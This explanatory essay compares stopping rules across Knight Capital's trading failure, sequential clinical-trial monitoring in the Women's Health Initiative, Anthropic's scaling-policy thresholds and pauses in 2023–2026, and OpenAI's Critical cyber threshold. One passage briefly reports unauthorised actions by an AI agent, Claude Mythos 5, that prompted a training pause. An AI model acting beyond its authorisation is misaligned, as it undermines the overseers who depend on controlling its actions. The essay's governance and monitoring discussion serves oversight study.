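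From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, employees did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unexplained trades accumulated. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but their screen did not display the limit or give automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. Most importantly, Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block further orders, and it had no automatic halt tied to a firm-wide capital limit.

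No human could have enforced the $2 million limit in time. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a steady pace, that is roughly $2.5 million a second, so Knight would have passed the limit in under a second.

The employees who tried to respond had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have required much less understanding from people under great pressure.

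One Knight trading group already had certain strategies that stopped automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, according to a footnote in the SEC's order, but the firm had not extended this protection to the router. Its compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It responded by making changes aimed at that error and did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

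One of the router's existing limits shows that a precise number can still fail to protect against the danger. It capped the gap between an order's price and the best price in the market at 9.5%. That could catch an order at an absurd price but not a million orders at reasonable prices, and in any case it did not apply to the 212 orders.

An automatic halt on the router would also have caused false alarms. The account with the $2 million limit held positions from several sources, so a busy but normal day might have pushed it over. Each unnecessary halt would have interrupted customers' trades. But if each had cost Knight $1 million (an invented figure), 460 of them would have cost no more than the firm lost that morning.

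The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Its parent company combined with another trading firm in July 2013. The SEC (2013) described its $12 million settlement as the first enforcement action under its market access rule. Before the accident, the rule already required firms to have controls that prevent orders beyond preset capital limits, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate it requires. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice.

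### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

Google counts every request and Knight could in principle have counted every dollar, but a limit in a clinical trial is harder to apply because it concerns a difference between two groups of patients that might be due to chance. Suppose one group takes a drug, the other takes a placebo, and more people fall ill in the drug group. Statisticians divide the difference by the variation expected from chance alone, which gives a number called Z. If the drug has no effect, Z will still be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so a researcher who looks at the data once and treats any such value as a real effect has about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

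However, patients join and fall ill over several years, and it would be wrong to keep giving them a harmful drug until the planned end, so the trial's monitors look at the data repeatedly. Each look is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the test statistic above 1.96, and one false alarm is enough to stop the trial.

With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, nearly three times the 5% that the researchers thought they were accepting. If the looks were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is lower because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the Z values at looks i and j (with i the earlier) have a correlation of √(i/j).

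The O'Brien-Fleming boundary corrects this by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit at look k is

Z<sub>k</sub> = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Chance of a false alarm by now, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Chance of exceeding that limit at this look, with no real effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
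| 2 | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of exceeding the limit at least once is 5%. The percentages in the last column add up to more than that because a fluctuation that exceeds the limit at one look often exceeds it again at the next.

Z measures a difference relative to the chance variation in the data collected so far. Multiplying Z by √k converts it to a running total of the difference, and the total needed to stop is the same at every look (4.56 on this scale). This means only a very large effect can stop a trial at the first look, because a fifth of the data must show as large a total difference as the full data would need to show at the end.

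In return for strict early limits, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary has a limit of 2.04 at the final look, hardly stricter than the 1.96 used in a trial that nobody had checked early. A constant limit for all five looks would have to be about 2.41, which would make stopping early easier but make it harder for a real, moderate effect to pass the final test. However, under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, a drug that does moderate harm may stay in use for several looks before the evidence is strong enough to stop the trial.

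### The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial

For decades, doctors had seen lower rates of heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative, a programme of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), tested whether the hormones were responsible. In one of its trials, 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 took either estrogen with progestin or a placebo. The trial was due to last about eight and a half years. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the hormones prevented heart disease, and their main safety concern was breast cancer.

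The institute's director appointed an independent data and safety monitoring board to watch the results. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women’s Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, explain how the board and the trial's statisticians agreed on the limits. The statisticians invented several sets of results for a point about two-thirds of the way through the trial, some better than expected and some worse. For each set, board members said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be undecided. The statisticians then wrote limits that matched these judgments. Members also learned how their colleagues were thinking, well before a real result could divide them.

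The final plan provided for 15 looks at the data, one every six months from late 1997, with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. It made stopping for harm easier than stopping for benefit, because the participants were mostly healthy women whom the researchers had a duty to protect. Over the whole trial, the breast cancer limit allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, compared with a 2.5% chance of falsely finding that the hormones prevented heart disease. The plan also monitored seven other outcomes for harm, including strokes and blood clots in the lungs. Because each extra comparison added another chance of a false alarm, the statisticians divided 5% among the seven, about 0.7% each.

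The board would consider stopping for harm only if one of these limits was exceeded and a combined measure, the "global index", also indicated harm. The index recorded the first time each woman suffered any of the monitored conditions. Its Z value had to be below −1, with negative values indicating harm. A treatment that caused one disease but prevented more of another would therefore not automatically lead to a stop.

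The board formally approved this plan in early 1998, after seeing one set of interim results, though Anderson and colleagues say the plan had been essentially complete for the previous year.

By late 1999 the board could see small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among the women taking hormones. NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002), the press release announcing the end of the trial, says that the trial had continued because none of the limits for individual diseases had been reached and the balance of risks and benefits was uncertain. In 2000 and again in 2001 the board had the participants informed of the increases, so that each woman could reconsider whether to stay. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), the board's own account, reports that its members spent several years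 deliberating over what to recommend.

Their difficulty came partly from the chosen statistic. The trial's designers had expected hormones to take years to affect disease, so their formula gave little weight to illnesses that occurred soon after a woman joined. The weight rose from zero to full strength over three years for heart disease and over ten for cancer. This made the formula insensitive to heart attacks in the first year, which turned out to be a concern. After another hormone trial reported a similar early increase in 1998, the board asked for unweighted figures as well. It did not redefine the outcomes, because changing a plan in response to the trial's own data can raise the false-alarm rate.

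In early April 2002, the tenth analysis gave breast cancer a Z value of −3.19, well beyond the limit of −2.32. The global index was at −1.62, also beyond its limit. The statisticians told the institute's project officer and ran another analysis with two more months of data to check that the result was not a temporary fluctuation. The breast cancer value was now −2.92, still beyond the limit. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping. It had no power to stop the trial itself, so the decision was made by the institute's director, who was at the meeting and accepted the recommendation.

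*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002), published in July, reported 166 cases of invasive breast cancer among the 8,506 women taking hormones and 124 among the 8,102 taking placebos. The annual rates were 38 and 30 cases per 10,000 women, and after adjustment the rate was 26% higher in the hormone group.

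Breast cancer had crossed the limit only in the weighted analysis. The unweighted value in April was −2.05, short of the −2.32 limit. The hormone group had fewer breast cancers during the first two years (37 against 47), and the excess appeared later, with 74 cases against 34 in years four and five. The weighted formula gave more importance to the later years, which is right if cancer takes a long time to develop. Because the designers had chosen the formula before the trial, nobody could fairly accuse the board of picking the calculation that produced a stop. Some critics still questioned the finding after the published report relied mainly on the simpler unweighted figures.

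About eight weeks passed between the statisticians' discovery and the decision. At an excess of eight breast cancers per 10,000 women a year, that delay would account for roughly one additional case among the 8,506 women. Waiting for a scheduled meeting and a second analysis was therefore reasonable in this trial, but an eight-minute delay at Knight would have been disastrous.

### When no boundary was crossed

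A parallel trial was halted even though it had not reached its limit. It tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In 2002 the board recommended continuing it because the benefits and risks looked roughly even. By November 2003 the increase in strokes had a Z value of −2.54, close to the limit of −2.79. But the estrogen group also had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers, and the board's members could not agree on what to recommend.

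The institute set up a separate committee to review the results, then stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the higher risk of stroke and the lack of benefit for the heart. Continuing to the planned end was unlikely to change either conclusion. The plan gave board members an agreed starting point from which to justify a departure. As Anderson and colleagues explain, it did not bind them to its methods or make their clinical and ethical judgment less important.

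This flexibility means a committee may find reasons to continue past a limit, as the executives in escalation experiments did with their own stopping rules. That did not happen in the hormone trials. When the breast cancer results crossed the limit, everyone involved in the decision agreed to stop, and the one departure from the plan was towards more caution. Two trials under one board are too few to show how such committees usually behave, but an AI company would want the same pattern, in which the limit creates a strong presumption in favour of halting and people remain free to halt earlier.

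### What the numbers needed in order to work

A numerical limit needs frequent, comparable measurements. Google's monitoring system counts failed requests in the same way every day. The hormone trial checked the same diseases every six months under fixed definitions. Knight had figures for its account, but they became unreliable when trading was heaviest. AI companies can count what deployed agents do almost as continuously as Google counts requests. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to compare because, from one model to the next, developers may change the test, the tools the model can use or the effort put into drawing out its abilities. A higher score might therefore reflect better testing rather than a more capable model.

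The people setting the limit also need to know how often it will trigger an unnecessary shutdown or miss a real problem. The retailer that checks 200 refunds each evening can calculate this. If its agent's true violation rate is 1%, well inside the limit of six in 200, the sample will still contain seven or more violations on about 0.4% of evenings. Over a year of nightly checks, the chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown is about 79%. If the true rate rises to 5%, the first evening's check has an 88% chance of catching it. The managers can use these figures to decide whether one or two false alarms a year are acceptable, and can warn the sales director to expect them so that the first one doesn't discredit the rule.

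Dangerous-capability tests rarely come with such figures. A developer that ran 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It could lower that chance by dividing the 5% among the tests, as the hormone trial's statisticians did, but each test would then be more likely to miss a real danger. The method assumes the errors are random. If every test underestimates the model's capabilities for the same reason, a statistical boundary will not correct the error.

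Finally, somebody with no stake in continuing has to act on the number, or at least be able to say publicly that others should. Pilots who land from unstable approaches also have clear numerical limits, but they want to land. A program that blocks orders has no stake in continuing, which makes it suitable for a case like Knight's, where the measure is simple and the damage grows by the second. The hormone trial, where the evidence was slower and more ambiguous, relied on outsiders. Its investigators could not see the results as they accumulated, so they could not explain away a bad trend. The monitoring board saw all the results and had not spent years working on the treatment.

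The board was independent, but the final decision belonged to the director of the institute that had paid for the trial. He accepted the board's recommendation, and could have refused it only by overruling a unanimous board that had reached its conclusion under a plan agreed four years earlier. Google's reliability engineers are in a weaker position because they work for the same company as the developers, though their own performance depends on preventing failures. Like the monitoring board, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role, but it lacks the board's independence.

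## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It never announced a pause under this promise, which it withdrew in February 2026. It then paused some training that summer and postponed its next model that November.

### The safety levels and who decided

Anthropic based the structure of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) described a kind of model and the safeguards it needed. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, including Claude, which might give dangerous information but were little more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially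 raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

The company would test for the next level at least every three months, and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently training uses it. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that just missed the warning point at one test would then be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, leaving a margin of 6/4 = 1.5 times before it became dangerous.

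Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards for the next level weren't ready. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments before using the exception.

Anthropic created the post of responsible scaling officer to run the policy. In later versions, the officer shared the final decision with the chief executive, dealt with staff reports of breaches, and warned the board of serious risks. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

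Before the two executives released a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Trust. Under the policy, neither body could veto the release. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust could eventually change the board, but both were slow and drastic ways to stop one model.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

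Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

In one of its tests, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic didn't conclude from this and its other tests that the model had crossed the threshold. It said that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, and called the new safeguards precautionary and provisional. (OpenAI later used similar words about cyber capabilities.)

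This reversed the usual burden of proof. Staff who wanted the safeguards did not have to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, because staff who wanted to release it without them had to show that it was not. The case for this can be put as a simple comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, H the expected harm from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of adding them. Adding them is worthwhile when

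pH > C, or p > C/H

If the harm would be 20 times the cost, the company should act once p exceeds 5%. Waiting until p reaches 95% would make sense only if the harm were hardly larger than the cost.

The standard will produce many false alarms. As models get better at the tests, a developer loses the ability to rule out danger well before it has evidence of danger, so a weak test can trigger the safeguards as easily as a dangerous model can. That was tolerable in May 2025 because Anthropic needed only to add filters that block help with weapons and tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic released Opus 4 with those measures in place, so the release did not show whether it would have paused without them.

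Eight days earlier, on 14 May, the company had also made the security standard easier to meet by removing protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 requirements. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the change at the time because the safeguards no longer had to stop theft by many of the employees with access to systems that handle the weights. The strictness of a promise to pause until safeguards are ready depends on how "ready" is defined, and Anthropic loosened its definition just before it needed to meet it. The company may have been right to think the old requirement was unrealistic.

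### The February 2026 revision

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's position on the recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The old wording required Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. Under the new wording, it would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors, and could otherwise continue.

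Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not introduced the rules the company had hoped its policy would encourage. Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, were probably beyond any single company. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

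Chris Painter of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had read a draft. He told the same magazine that he understood the reasoning but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that forced a decision.

The lead condition also makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest. Suppose three companies are each two months apart, and all have adopted Anthropic's wording and regard three months as a significant lead. None would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

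Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a company that doesn't expect to keep a promise should say so before the promise comes due. But the risk that rivals would continue was already obvious in 2023. The main change since then was that the expensive levels were closer. The rules then in force required the board to approve the revision after consulting the Trust, so the Trust could advise against it but had no power under the policy to block it.

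The new policy relies more on publishing information. Anthropic must issue regular risk reports, some with outside review. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still give final approval, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, and the board and the Trust receive the approved reports.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's hardest threshold to measure concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a more capable successor in less time than the last one took. Safety testers would then have less and less time to test each model.

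According to Zinner, the policy gives two ways to reach this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would now expect without such help.

More staff or more computing power could also double the pace, so it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting a doubling.

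Measuring the pace starts with a score for each model. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The acceleration is then

A = (points gained per month recently) / (points gained per month in the baseline period)

If models used to gain 1 point a month and now gain 1.9, A is 1.9. A depends as much on the baseline as on recent progress. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 1.1 points, A is 1.9/1.1, or about 1.7, for the same recent models.

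METR has reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about automated research twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal well before AI could replace the researchers.

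In its August report, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

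At 1.97 times the old pace, a year of work produces 1.97 years of progress, which is 0.03 years, or 11 days, short of the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so although the public statement that the factor was below 2 was arithmetically defensible, readers could learn very little from it about how close the company was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers closest to the question, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

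Whether the doubled-pace threshold had been crossed therefore depended on the standard of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic had acted because it could not rule a capability out. By that standard, "plausible" would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed in August. Instead, the company acted as though someone had to show that the factor was 2 or more.

### What METR found in November

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to scores for unreleased models, training data on efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have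 surprised them.

The benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the same scores gave estimates ranging from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

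The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had scores for three recent internal models, which an outsider looking only at released models would not have seen. These models finished training between July and October, and their scores made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

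METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. The policy requires only that AI cause a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is clearly substantial. The figure would matter if AI had to cause the whole doubling, because 80% of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.72.

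Other measures give very different impressions of the company. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February.

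Being 12 times as productive is compatible with a total pace of about 2, because researchers also wait for training runs and for one another. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 12 and an invented value of 0.5 for f, the result is 1.85. Managers who wanted to avoid the threshold could choose the measure that suited them, much as the MBA students in the valve case gave less weight to whatever had disappointed them. Anthropic limited this choice by defining the threshold in terms of the pace of progress and stating in the policy that that pace is different from researchers' productivity.

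The estimates and official positions over four months were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the judgement | Estimated pace | Position on the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Below 2 | Not met |
| August | Private version of the report | Just under 2 | Plausibly exceeded |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | No current model designated as exceeding it, as of late October |
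| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Researchers interpreted it differently |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | None cited here | This model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | None given | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model about its abilities and risks. The Opus 5.5 card's figure comes from Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which he treats METR's findings as confirmation of a trend already visible. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the November assessment and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

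Readers cannot settle these disagreements because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as the company's responsible scaling officer. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

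That second reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing a method for faster progress would defeat the purpose of the threshold. It also means that the case for hiding evidence that AI speeds up research gets stronger as the evidence improves.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. The company said the determination rested on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

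Allowing for expectations makes the threshold more useful because a benchmark trend appears only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously identified an acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than past scores, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

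Meeting the threshold led to more safety work and reporting but did not trigger an automatic halt. Zinner describes Anthropic's plan to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models' aims match what people want, and attacks on its own safeguards intended to find more weaknesses than its paid outside researchers do. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company intended to have serious measures in place by the time it reached this point. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

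Anthropic had strong business reasons not to pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original prospectus to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's plan, that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without doing this, and that it would not slow down on its own. About five weeks later, Anthropic did slow down on its own for a limited time.

### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

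Anthropic had already halted some work that year in response to its models' behaviour. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. This pause was a response to incidents that had already happened, so it was more like the retailer switching off its refund agent than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023.

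On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes his aim of holding the company to a "higher standard of safety". Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights better and improve its models' alignment, meaning how closely their behaviour and aims match what people intend.

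Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to build its successor. This deals more directly with the doubled-pace threshold, because it gives testers some time to examine a model before researchers use it to develop the next one. The three internal models that METR examined finished training roughly four to six weeks apart, so at that rate the wait would take up between a third and a half of the gap between models. But the wait applies to the new model, so researchers can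 presumably keep using the previous one, and two weeks may not give testers enough time to find what they need to find.

Both measures set a time period, six weeks or 14 days, but no threshold for how secure the weights must be or how well a model must behave before work continues. In the refund example, this would be like the engineer switching the agent off until January while the fraud team has a list of improvements to make but no pass mark. Anthropic itself judges whether it is ready, and customers can use its existing models throughout.

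Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. At 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, six weeks also contain as much progress as about eleven weeks did then, although Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic was paying for computing power regardless of the delay. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Six weeks' worth is about $8 billion. The delay cost much less than that because the machines could do other work, but the bills give managers a reason not to extend it.

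One objection is that Anthropic alone controls the schedule. It chose the November date, moved it and will decide whether January is soon enough. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but they cannot see when pretraining starts, whether it would have started in November, or when employees first use a new model to help build another. A delay for ordinary technical reasons could look the same to them.

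Observer reports that under the structure proposed for Anthropic's listing, Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Trust elects a majority of the board, but management runs the company day to day. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

Anthropic's best reply is its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which McCandlish described as part of its commitment to slowing the frontier. Amodei also wants a law that would require this of every developer. The evaluators could check both measures fairly easily. METR's assessment already used the dates on which unreleased models became available to most Anthropic staff, and a training log would show when pretraining began. It would be much harder to judge whether the weights were secure enough for pretraining to begin.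 If Anthropic keeps the redaction rights it had over METR's work, the public may learn the evaluators' conclusion on that question without seeing the evidence for it.

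## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical threshold

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, still included a halt when OpenAI's model Astra reached the policy's highest level, Critical. The danger was Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra in August 2026, continued the rest, and began releasing the model 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical.

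### From a score to a judgement

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to rate its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would test each model in each area without safeguards and then with them, and score it both times. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. If the score stayed critical, only work to make the model safer could continue.

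Even this did not require an absolute stop, because OpenAI could keep adding safeguards until the score fell, and it described pausing as a last resort. Some readers interpreted the rule more strictly. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the later version, takes the old critical level to mean "do not train further" and, ideally, return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the score given to a model with its safeguards in place. A model now keeps its Critical rating whatever safeguards OpenAI adds, but development may continue if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

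| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing a Critical model further | Only if its score with safeguards falls to high or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| Checking the safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assess each safeguard and judge the remaining risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the scores | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
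| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | Lower priority |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, without having to ask | Visibility into the process, and further reports on request |

OpenAI had some justification for calling its old way of checking safeguards "flawed". Vetting customers makes a model less dangerous without changing its test score, and a model trained to refuse may score low but still produce dangerous output in response to a clever prompt. Under the new version, however, OpenAI can take the next step whatever the score. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Staff are supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI published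 none in the framework.

In the second version, OpenAI still promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework has a long appendix on safeguards for High, the level below, but no equivalent for Critical. On a literal reading, the halt lasts until OpenAI has written the missing standard, after which development can continue as long as OpenAI judges the risk sufficiently minimised.

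### What counts as Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

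Neither definition contains a number. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many", how good a system's defences must be before it is hardened, and whether an expert who sets up the model's tools has intervened. They also have to decide whether an attack that combines familiar techniques is novel.

The result also depends on how many attempts testers allow. Suppose they choose ten hardened systems and the model has a 20% chance of breaking into each one per attempt (these figures are invented). With one attempt per system, it should break into about two. With three attempts, it should break into 10 × (1 − 0.8³), or about five, and with ten attempts, about nine. The same model could therefore be well short of "many" or clearly past it. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, which is a reason to allow many attempts, but the framework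 doesn't specify how many.

OpenAI had already made this definition stricter once. The 2023 version required a model to find exploits "across all software projects", which hardly any model could do. The 2025 version made the Critical level easier to reach, but also made it easier to continue development after a model reached it.

OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including whether the tests were sound. This is sensible when a test may be faulty, though it gives the people making the judgement much more freedom than an engineer counting failed requests has.

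### Who makes the judgement

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, is the first to review the test results. It can ask for deeper investigation, and it recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed and whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Under the framework, the group should make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours a partial pause over a complete one.

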